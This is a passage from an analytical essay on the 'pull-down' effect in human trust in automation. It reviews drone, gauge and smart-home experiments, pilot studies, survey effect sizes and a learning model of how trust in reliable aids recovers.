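The freedom to stop using an aid also affects what people can learn about it. On a gauge task, the aids keep making recommendations whether or not the operator trusts them. In the smart home, people who distrusted an assistant could go back to the sliders and hear nothing more from it, so they had little reason to change their rating. Use of the reliable aids varied widely within both groups, and some of the apparent stability in trust with four voices may come from people who had stopped using the assistants.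 A fairer test of the freedom explanation would let some participants choose between the sliders and the assistants, make others use the assistants on every trial, and give both groups the same reports on how each room's aid had performed.

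## Fighter pilots who kept trusting the reliable drones

Much of the evidence for pull-down comes from students and online volunteers doing tasks that were new to them. Joseph Lyons, a senior scientist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested whether the effect also occurs among people who fly military aircraft. In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (2024), Lyons, Mator, Orr, Alarcon and Barrera reported no significant sign of it. Lyons and Alarcon also co-wrote the 2024 swarm experiment by Capiola and colleagues, which supported system-wide trust, so they were not opponents of the theory.

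### Six missions with four drones

The participants were 13 experienced fighter pilots, active and retired, who had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. According to Dolan, each pilot flew six missions in an immersive cockpit simulator alongside four simulated drones. The pilot had to watch the drones for errors, report unusual behaviour and choose one drone to strike a ground target.

One drone was faulty in four of the missions, and all four drones were reliable in the other two. Each pilot therefore saw a reliable drone fly with a faulty one 12 times and fly in an all-reliable mission 8 times. Pull-down would mean that pilots trusted the reliable drones less when a faulty one was present. Lyons and colleagues found no significant loss of trust in these drones, and concluded that the pilots judged each drone on its own record.

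Because the same pilots flew both kinds of mission, the result can't come from one group being more trusting than another. But a fault in one mission might make a pilot wary of every drone in the next. If the missions came in random order, an all-reliable mission would follow at least one faulty mission four times out of five. That wariness could lower trust in the drones on both kinds of mission and hide the pull-down.

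A later experiment suggests that this may not be a serious problem. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 28 people fly four missions each in an F-16 simulator. They concluded that each new mission in effect reset the participants' trust, and suggest this was because the system's accuracy was so unpredictable.

Lyons and colleagues' pilots reported significantly more mental workload with the faulty drone than with the reliable ones. They evidently noticed that something was wrong, so the null result can't be explained just by pilots missing the errors. The result also bears on the workload objection to the gauge experiments, because the faulty drone created extra work but ratings of the reliable drones did not fall significantly.

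Pilots also reported less workload with drones they trusted more. Dolan takes this as a hint that trust might reduce the mental demands of working with unreliable technology. But an unreliable drone both lowers trust and adds work, so higher trust would go with lower workload even if trust had no effect on workload. A better test would use only the reliable drones and compare the workload reported by pilots who trusted them more with that of pilots who trusted them less.

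### What the choice of drone can reveal

The strike let pilots show trust through a decision as well as a rating. If pilots couldn't tell the drones apart, they would choose the faulty one about a quarter of the time, or for about 13 of the 52 strikes across 13 pilots with four faulty missions each. A much lower number would be good evidence against complete merging.

It would not be evidence against partial pull-down, though. Suppose a pilot's trust in the three good drones falls from 80 to 65 out of 100 and trust in the faulty one falls to 30. The pilot still picks a good drone, because one of the four has to do the strike. To detect pull-down from this choice, the experiment would need to let pilots carry out the strike themselves if they no longer trusted any of the drones enough.

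### Different names and capabilities

Lyons and colleagues also gave the drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether pilots would then judge them more separately. This had no significant effect on trust. Lyons told Dolan that the result was a surprise, and that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the differences. If any of the four drones could do the strike equally well, a pilot could ignore their supposed strengths.

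Another, simpler reason is that the different names and capabilities were meant to reduce pull-down, and the pilots showed no measurable pull-down to reduce. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether the same differences would help people who do show the effect. In the earlier student experiment, trust in the whole set still fell even though the drones looked different.

### How large a loss could 13 pilots reveal?

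A non-significant result is informative only if the study would probably have detected a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect exists. For a simple paired comparison with 13 people, a two-tailed test at the 5% level reaches that power when the average loss is about:

3.05 ÷ √13 ≈ 0.85 standard deviations

Each pilot's loss is their average trust in the reliable drones in the all-reliable missions minus the same average in the faulty missions. The standard deviation here is the standard deviation of these losses across pilots. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

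| True average loss, in standard deviations | Chance that 13 pilots give a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.85 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 91% |

So the experiment would probably have missed a medium-sized pull-down. Even if the pilots' average trust had been the same in both kinds of mission, the 95% confidence interval would have extended about 0.6 standard deviations in either direction.

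This is harder to compare with the losses in earlier experiments, because the comparison depends on how much the pilots differed from one another. Suppose they rated every drone after every mission on a scale from 0 to 100, and one pilot's ratings of equally good drones had a standard deviation of 15. If a faulty drone reduced every pilot's trust in the reliable drones by the same amount, the measured losses would have a standard deviation of about 7, and the smallest average loss the experiment could reliably detect would be 6 points. If the true losses also varied between pilots, with a standard deviation of 10, that minimum would rise to about 10 points.

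Trust in the good robots in Ross's search task fell by the equivalent of 7 or 8 points on such a scale. The experiment with fighter pilots would have had about a 95% chance of detecting a loss of that size in the first case, but only slightly more than a 50% chance in the second. Collecting many ratings from each pilot removes much of the noise, but it can't make up for having few pilots if the pilots react differently.

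People seem to react differently. Chung and Yang studied how individuals judged one agent in the presence of another, as summarised in Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026). Some people's trust in the two agents moved together, fewer people's moved apart, and some people showed no bias. In a group of 13, for example, five people might lose 10 points of trust in the good drones, three might gain 10 and five might not change. The average loss would be only 1.5 points, far from significant, although more than a third of the group had shown pull-down.

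The faults may also have been too few to lower the fleet's average reliability much. If a pilot counted each drone in each mission as one success or failure, the fleet would have a record of 20 out of 24, or 83%. A pilot who judged every drone by that combined record might still trust them quite a lot. The experiment is a better test of the idea that people trust every aid only as much as the worst one. That would have reduced trust in the reliable drones much more, and a study of 13 pilots had a good chance of detecting it.

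### Do students overstate the effect?

Lyons describes pull-down as a result of heuristic responding, or relying on mental shortcuts. On this view, a student who has never supervised a drone has no better way to judge four of them than to form one overall impression. An experienced pilot knows what normal flight looks like and may have enough attention to spare to notice which drone is flying abnormally. Lyons told Dolan that researchers should test their theories in realistic settings and with people other than students wherever possible.

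The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that expertise made the difference, because no students flew the same missions. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ, especially when they did different tasks. Even a direct comparison of 13 pilots and 13 students could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.15 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 people in each group, and experienced fighter pilots are much harder to recruit than undergraduates.

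The simulator's realism, rather than the pilots' expertise, could explain why they kept trusting the reliable drones. In a cockpit simulator, each drone has a position and a course, and does things that a pilot can watch. A gauge aid only gives reports, so an operator has less to help them remember which one was wrong. If this is the reason, novices in the same simulator should also keep trusting the reliable drones, while pilots doing a gauge task should show the usual pull-down effect.

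The instructions might also have helped pilots keep trusting the reliable drones. Pilots had to look for errors and report unusual behaviour, which is difficult without working out which drone is misbehaving. When the smart home assistants named the room where a job had failed, users could also tell where the error lay, and their trust in the reliable aids did not fall significantly. But knowing where the error lies does not always protect trust in the other aids, as the informed students in the four-drone experiment showed. An experiment could test how much the instructions contributed by having half the pilots fly without being asked to report anything.

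The pilots saw only four faulty drones and were looking for faults, so they may also have had an easier job than participants who had to work out over a long series of readings that an aid was 70% reliable. Researchers could test this by making the errors more frequent or more subtle while keeping the same cockpit and pilots.

### Pilots and novices in the same simulator

Scielzo and Lin nearly made the comparison needed to separate the effects of expertise and realism. Half of their 28 participants were military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience. Everyone commanded four drones on missions against enemy air defences. For each possible target, the drones' sensor data produced a single confidence score indicating whether it was real or a decoy, and participants then decided whether to attack it.

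The score was accurate throughout one mission and misleading throughout another. In the other two, it switched from accurate to misleading, or the reverse, after the third of five targets. Participants trusted the system much less when it misled them. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.82 in the missions where the score was accurate throughout or at first, and 2.37 in those where it was misleading throughout or at first.

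This experiment doesn't test pull-down, because the score combined all four drones and participants rated their trust in the system as a whole. Participants could open each drone's own sensor data to check the score, so the simulator could be used to test pull-down. One drone would need to supply bad data while the others supplied good data, with participants rating each drone separately.

In the experiment, trust depended mostly on how accurate the score was at the start of a mission, and did not change significantly when its accuracy changed partway through. If the same is true of individual drones, a fault late in a mission may do little harm to trust in the others, because the pilot has already formed an opinion of them, while a fault in the first minute could do more.

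The pilots were also about 17 years older on average than the other group, and they scored higher on a questionnaire about general willingness to trust technology (3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.58). In Rice and colleagues' surveys, people with stronger negative feelings about device failures lost more trust in the devices that still worked. Pilots might show less pull-down because they like technology more, rather than because they are better at telling one drone from another.

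### Other drone studies since 2024

Lyons told Dolan that the findings "need to be replicated across other samples and other domains of interest". Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, found the opposite in a different aviation task. Participants monitored two drones flying to their destinations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. A drone with low reliability made participants trust and use a perfectly reliable drone less.

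Jackson's result makes it unlikely that a busy aviation task is enough to prevent pull-down. But it doesn't directly contradict the pilot result, because Jackson's conditions were much more favourable to the effect. In the less reliable condition, one drone was right only 60% of the time, and it was half of a two-drone fleet.

Other recent work with pilots concerns trust in a single autonomous system. For example, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) explores how pilots should divide their attention when an autopilot flies their own aircraft. There is no second drone in this setting that pilots could come to distrust.

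The number of drones matters for real operations too. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025) describes a training exercise in Florida in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two real Valkyrie drones. If pilots average their drones' records, a faulty drone lowers their trust in each good one twice as much in a pair as in a group of four. An experiment with two drones per pilot would therefore be more likely to reveal pull-down, and it would be closer to the Florida exercise than Lyons and colleagues' missions were.

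## How large the effect is and how long it lasts

Experimenters have found pull-down with two, four and eight aids, but few reported how much trust the reliable aids lost. The table compares the main experiments. Its last column gives the pull-down ratio, which is 0 when the reliable aids lose no trust and 1 when people end up trusting the reliable and unreliable aids equally. A dash means that the published summaries and charts don't give the figure. The table omits Foroughi and colleagues' experiment with three displays because it had no control in which every display was reliable.

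| Experiment and task | Number of aids | Faulty aid's reliability | Measure | Change for the reliable aids | Pull-down ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and Rice, gauges with tracking | 2 | 85% or 75% | Dependence | Lower | — |
| Ross, search task, all agents | 2 | 75% | Trust, 1 to 9 | −0.23, not significant | 0.22 |
| Ross, search task, robots only | 2 | 75% | Trust, 1 to 9 | About −0.6 | 0.47 |
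| Ross, search task, all agents | 2 | 75% | Agreement rate | −1.7 percentage points | 0.21 |
| Jackson, drones | 2 | 60% | Trust and use | Lower | — |
| Geels and colleagues, gauges | 4 | 70% | Agreement rate | Lower | — |
| Walliser and colleagues, drones, informed group | 4 | 70% | Trust | Lower | — |
| Kluck and colleagues, drones | 4 | — | Trust and compliance | Lower | — |
| Lopez and colleagues, smart home, one voice | 4 | 60% | Trust, 0 to 100 | +19 | −0.8 |
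| Lopez and colleagues, smart home, four voices | 4 | 60% | Trust, 0 to 100 | −3, not significant | 0.14 |
| Lyons and colleagues, drones with pilots | 4 | — | Trust | No significant change | — |
| Tunstall and colleagues, gauges | 8 | 70% | Compliance and reliance | Lower on both | — |

Only two experiments allow a ratio of the two falls in trust, good aid to bad. In those, where trust in the good aid fell, it fell at most half as much as trust in the bad one. This partial pull-down fits poorly with the idea that people merge the aids and hold a single level of trust for the whole system. But the strongest claims of merging come from the gauge experiments, which don't allow a ratio, so the table can't rule out merging for gauges.

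The ratio of 0.21 for agreement is probably too low, because the 75% agent's errors enlarged the denominator by reducing agreement with it without any loss of trust. The smart home ratios were calculated without a control group.

There seems to be no meta-analysis of the pull-down effect. Researchers would need the average and spread of trust in the reliable aids alone, in both the mixed condition and the control, to do one properly. They would also have to analyze trust ratings separately from agreement rates, because a 5-point drop means something different on each.

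### What averaging predicts

If people average the aids' records, the effect should shrink as reliable aids are added. The next table shows the expected loss of trust when one 70% reliable aid is placed among perfect ones. The fourth column shows roughly how many people an experimenter would need in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting that loss, assuming trust ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points.

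| Number of aids | System average | Loss for each perfect aid if people average | People needed per group | Loss if the worst aid decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 17 | 30 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 64 | 30 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 250 | 30 points |

Halving the loss of trust quadruples the number of people a study needs to detect it. A study that easily detects averaging with two gauges would almost certainly miss it with eight, where the loss is smaller.

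The effect on behaviour would be even smaller. Suppose the share of reports people accept unchecked falls by as many percentage points as their trust does, and they read the gauges with 90% accuracy when they check. With eight aids, their agreement with a perfect aid would then fall by 0.375 percentage points, or about one reading in 267. Equal averaging therefore does not easily explain why Tunstall and colleagues found contagion on both of their measures with eight aids, and could even distinguish the effect of false alarms from that of misses.

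One way out is that the faulty aid gets more than its share of the weight, perhaps because people notice errors more than successes. If its record counts *k* times as much as each of the others, the loss for a perfect aid in a system of *n* aids is:

30*k* ÷ (*k* + *n* − 1)

With *k* = 3, the losses are 22.5, 15 and 9 points for two, four and eight aids, so the effect still shrinks as the number of aids grows, but much more slowly. Alternatively, a small loss of trust may have a large effect on behaviour, as when it lowers a person's estimate of an aid's accuracy from just above their own to just below it.

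The gauge experiments can't show which is right, because the second task, the type of error and the faulty aid's reliability changed along with the number of gauges. Lopez and colleagues also list the eight-gauge study among those with a difficult main task. Even with the averages for all three, a smaller effect at eight gauges might come from any of these differences. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare two, four and eight gauges while keeping everything else the same.

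In swarm experiments, Capiola and colleagues found that trust fell further as more robots failed. This weakly suggests that people average across the robots in some way, at least when they rate a whole swarm. If they judged the swarm by its worst member, trust would drop by the same amount whether one robot failed or a hundred did.

### Surveys of imagined failures

The largest published effects come from surveys in which nobody used an aid. Rice and colleagues ran two of these surveys with American volunteers recruited online. The first, with 94 people, concerned a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. In the second, 120 people imagined a four-hour drive in a rental car, and for some of them the low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Participants then rated the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes.

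The same group had earlier presented the oxygen-mask story to 98 Europeans in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*. The table gives partial eta squared for all three surveys, which is the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. By convention, a value of .14 or more is considered large.

| Survey | People | Effect of the failure on all five ratings | Difference in that effect between devices |
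|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, United States | 94 | .37 | .29 |
| Rental car, United States | 120 | .33 | .30 |
| Aircraft, Europe | 98 | .09 | .02 |

The first column of effects compares the group that imagined a failure with the group that didn't, using each person's average rating of the five devices. The gap is about 1.5 standard deviations for the American flight, 1.4 for the car and 0.6 for the European flight. These effects are large for a psychology experiment, and the American ones are much too large as measures of contagion.

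The five-device average includes the failed device. If trust in the masks fell by 3 points on the seven-point scale and trust in the other four devices didn't change, the average would still fall by 0.6 points. The analysis could then show a significant effect of the failure even if there were no contagion.

The last column shows that this is a real problem in the American surveys. It measures how unevenly the loss fell across the devices, and a value near .30 means very unevenly. Call the failed device's loss *F* and the loss of each working device *W*, and assume that the four working devices lost the same amount. The overall effect of the failure then fixes the average loss:

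average loss = (*F* + 4*W*) ÷ 5

The unevenness gives the gap between the two losses, *F* − *W*. With two equations, we can solve for both losses if we guess how closely one person's ratings of different devices agree. If the ratings of any two devices correlate at 0.5, the working devices lost about 27% as much trust as the masks in the aircraft survey and about 24% as much as the fuel light in the car survey. For the four working devices alone, the effect of the failure is then about .19 instead of .37 in the aircraft survey and about .15 instead of .33 in the car survey.

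Contagion probably occurred, but at roughly half the reported size. These figures are rough. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5 would put the ratio anywhere between about 0.15 and 0.4, and the ratio would be higher still if some working devices lost much more trust than others.

In the European survey, the failure reduced trust far less than it did among Americans, but the loss was spread more evenly between the device that failed and the ones that hadn't. The survey had only 98 participants, and the difference in trust loss between the failed device and the others narrowly missed significance (p = .066), so the results are too weak to support conclusions about national character. Part of the difference may come from how people use rating scales. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice gave an oxygen-mask scenario to 392 people in the United States and India and found that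 the Americans gave more extreme answers whether or not the masks had failed.

Winter, Rice and colleagues (2016), in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*, surveyed 782 people in the same two countries and found the effect for both aircraft and rental cars. The effect clearly replicates, at least for this group of researchers and this kind of question. It is less clear what the result shows, because respondents had no record of how the other devices had performed to weigh against the failure.

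Mehta and Rice also found that trust fell in the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. Doubting the maintenance manager is reasonable, but a technical link to the oxygen masks can't explain the lower trust in the chief executive, so the respondents seem to have been judging the airline.

A mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another through a third, suggested that emotion accounted for some of the fall in these ratings. This is consistent with Rice and colleagues, who found that people who dislike device failures lost more trust in the working devices. Neither result shows that emotion has the same effect over a long session with real feedback.

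Contagion between separate systems has also occurred when people used the systems themselves. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which people used several unrelated algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one performed poorly, people became less willing to use the others.

### How long people used the aids

Most of the experiments were short. Ross's search took about ten minutes. The smart home session took 50 to 60 minutes, including the consent form, instructions and questionnaires, and Lopez and colleagues report that most other studies gave people a similar amount of exposure. Hamdan and colleagues' participants spent 18 minutes with their swarms, and Lyons and colleagues' pilots flew six missions. The survey respondents did not interact with any system.

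Hardly any of this evidence can show whether pull-down grows or fades over time. Ross asked about trust once, at the end, and Shaw collected ratings after the task. Lopez and colleagues collected two sets of ratings, but the fault began between them, so only one set came after it started. None of the gauge or drone experiments seems to have reported pull-down block by block.

None of these studies seems to have repaired the faulty aid and then kept measuring trust. The study of pilots came closest, because two of its six missions had no faulty drone, but it found no significant pull-down and so could not test recovery.

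The evidence on recovery therefore comes from studies of related questions. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter each worked with two robots that sometimes cooperated and sometimes lost communication. *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024) reports interviews from what appears to be the same experiment. One participant said that after the outage they would go back only to "half trust", because they now knew the robot could cut out for a long time.

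That comment came from one person and was about a robot that failed. The interviews are more useful for showing how people told the two robots apart. Fourteen of the 22 said they chose which robot to call mainly by how close it was, and others noticed that the red one was faster than the blue one. People who can see two machines moving around in a room apparently form separate impressions of them quite quickly, but a row of gauges gives them much less information for telling one from another.

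The most direct measurements of how trust recovers in a team come from AI agents, not people. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how often agents paid to verify a teammate's work, compared with a version of the same model that had no memory of earlier rounds. The agents checked less as a teammate built up a good record. After a single failure, some models went back to checking the teammate that had failed, while others checked the whole team more, which amounts to pull-down. Trust came back more slowly than it had formed, and failures in a cluster did more lasting damage than the same number spread out. People may behave quite differently, but the design would work with human operators. It includes two things missing from the human experiments, a measure of trust based on checks that participants must pay for and a long run of good performance after the failure.

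### Learning or permanent merging

People might show pull-down only while they have little evidence about each aid. Someone who has seen an aid give three readings knows little about it, so the average quality of the system is a sensible first guess. After three hundred readings, they can judge the aid by its own record.

A simple model captures this. The person's estimate of an aid's reliability is a blend of the aid's own record and the system average:

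estimate = *w* × own record + (1 − *w*) × system average

*w* = *n* ÷ (*n* + 20)

Here *n* is the number of times the person has found out whether that aid was right. The 20 gives the system average the same weight as 20 observations of the aid itself, and is an illustrative value, not a measured one. For a perfect aid beside a 70% aid, the system average is 85%. After 10 trials, *w* is one third, so the estimate for the perfect aid is 90%. After 100 trials, the estimate rises to 97.5%.

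| Trials with each aid | Perfect aid, if people learn | 70% aid, if people learn | Pull-down ratio, if people learn | Both aids, if merging is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 0.50 | 85% |
| 20 | 92.5% | 77.5% | 0.33 | 85% |
| 60 | 96.3% | 73.8% | 0.14 | 85% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 72.5% | 0.09 | 85% |
| 400 | 99.3% | 70.7% | 0.02 | 85% |

Under permanent merging, the person never separates the two aids' records, so the ratio stays at 1 however long the session lasts. The two accounts can be hard to tell apart in a short experiment. After 10 trials, a person who is learning to separate the records undertrusts the perfect aid by 10 points, compared with 15 for a person who permanently merges them.

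Ross's participants saw 60 clips from each agent, for which the model predicts a ratio of 0.14. The observed ratio was 0.22 across all agents and 0.47 for robots, which the model would predict after about 35 and 11 trials respectively. The fit is not bad, considering that nobody told the participants whether an agent had been right and they often misjudged the clips themselves, but it is weak evidence for the model because a freely chosen constant can be adjusted to fit a couple of numbers.

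*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) offers better support for this kind of model. Its 240 participants used one simulated AI assistant for three jobs, with 10 trials each. The assistant was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. On every trial, people chose whether to answer themselves or leave it to the assistant, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

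Two of the results bear on pull-down. First, people carried beliefs from one job to the next. A 10-point higher estimate at the end of one job went with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher in the following one. Second, within a job, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Biswas and colleagues calculated the correct change with a model that counts a prior belief as a certain number of imaginary past observations, like the 20 in the formula above. For people whose answers didn't reveal a usable number, they tried 5, 10 and 20, and the overall change was still about half the correct size.

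Rating habits can look like carry-over, because anyone who gives high numbers to everything will give high numbers twice in a row. The analysis partly addressed this by allowing for stable differences between people. More convincingly, when the researchers left people's earlier estimates out of the analysis, the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous job predicted the next starting estimate. A habit of rating high can't produce that result, because the order of the jobs was random.

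Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the jobs were unrelated. That seems too strict. The same assistant did every job, so a person with no other information could reasonably expect one that is very bad at grammar not to be very good at planning a trip. Carry-over between two independent gauge aids would be a clearer case of mistaken generalisation.

These findings suggest two corrections to the learning model. First, the model assumes that people initially judge a new aid entirely by the system average, but they carried over only 30% to 40% of a difference in belief, so early pull-down should be smaller. Second, people learn more slowly than the model assumes, so pull-down should last longer. If each trial counts for half as much, the model's estimate for the perfect aid is 88% after 10 trials and 95.7% after 100.

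The order of events may also matter, but the model doesn't include it. Lopez and colleagues began with 12 perfect trials because earlier research had found that errors damage trust more when they come early. If that also applies to trust in neighbouring aids, one aid's errors in the first ten minutes could lower trust in the whole system for longer than the formula predicts.

The count *n* includes only the outcomes that people discover. An operator who distrusts an aid on a gauge checks it more, and each check shows that the aid was right, so pull-down there should tend to fade on its own. In the smart home, people who gave up on an assistant learned nothing more about it, so pull-down of the same initial size might last indefinitely.

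Lopez and colleagues count three multi-day studies, all of which found component-specific trust. This seems to suggest that people learn over time to judge each aid separately. But all three studies used simulated process control, and the plants' varied machinery and manual controls may have kept distrust from spreading even on the first day. To show that the extra days mattered, a study would need to find that distrust spread in the first session and stopped spreading by the last, and nobody seems to have reported that pattern.

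The pilots showed no significant pull-down even though they had only six missions with the drones, which suggests that exposure alone does not explain why the effect weakens. They had long experience of flying, but *n* in the model represents experience with these particular drones, and they had little of that.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed people using several aids for days or weeks. A simple experiment could separate learning from merging. One group would work with a perfect aid and a 70% reliable aid, and a control group would work with two perfect aids. Both groups would get feedback on every reading and rate their trust in each aid after 10, 100 and 400 trials. The control group's ratings are needed at every stage to account for growing familiarity. If learning explains the effect, the difference between the groups in trust in the perfect aid should shrink from 10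 points to less than 1. If merging explains it, the difference should stay at 15 points.

Repairing the bad aid after 100 trials would be a second test. If people treat the two aids as one, trust in both should rise together, with 15 points to regain. If they have learned to tell them apart, the perfect aid has only 2.5 points left to recover, and nearly all the change should be in trust in the repaired aid.

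The experimenter could also leave the bad aid alone and add a third, perfect one. A learner would by then trust the familiar good aid almost fully but would judge the new one by the aids beside it, so pull-down would reappear for the new aid only. If people instead merged the aids permanently, they would trust all three equally. This version of the experiment may matter most for workplaces that regularly replace or update equipment, because their operators nearly always have some aid that is new to them.
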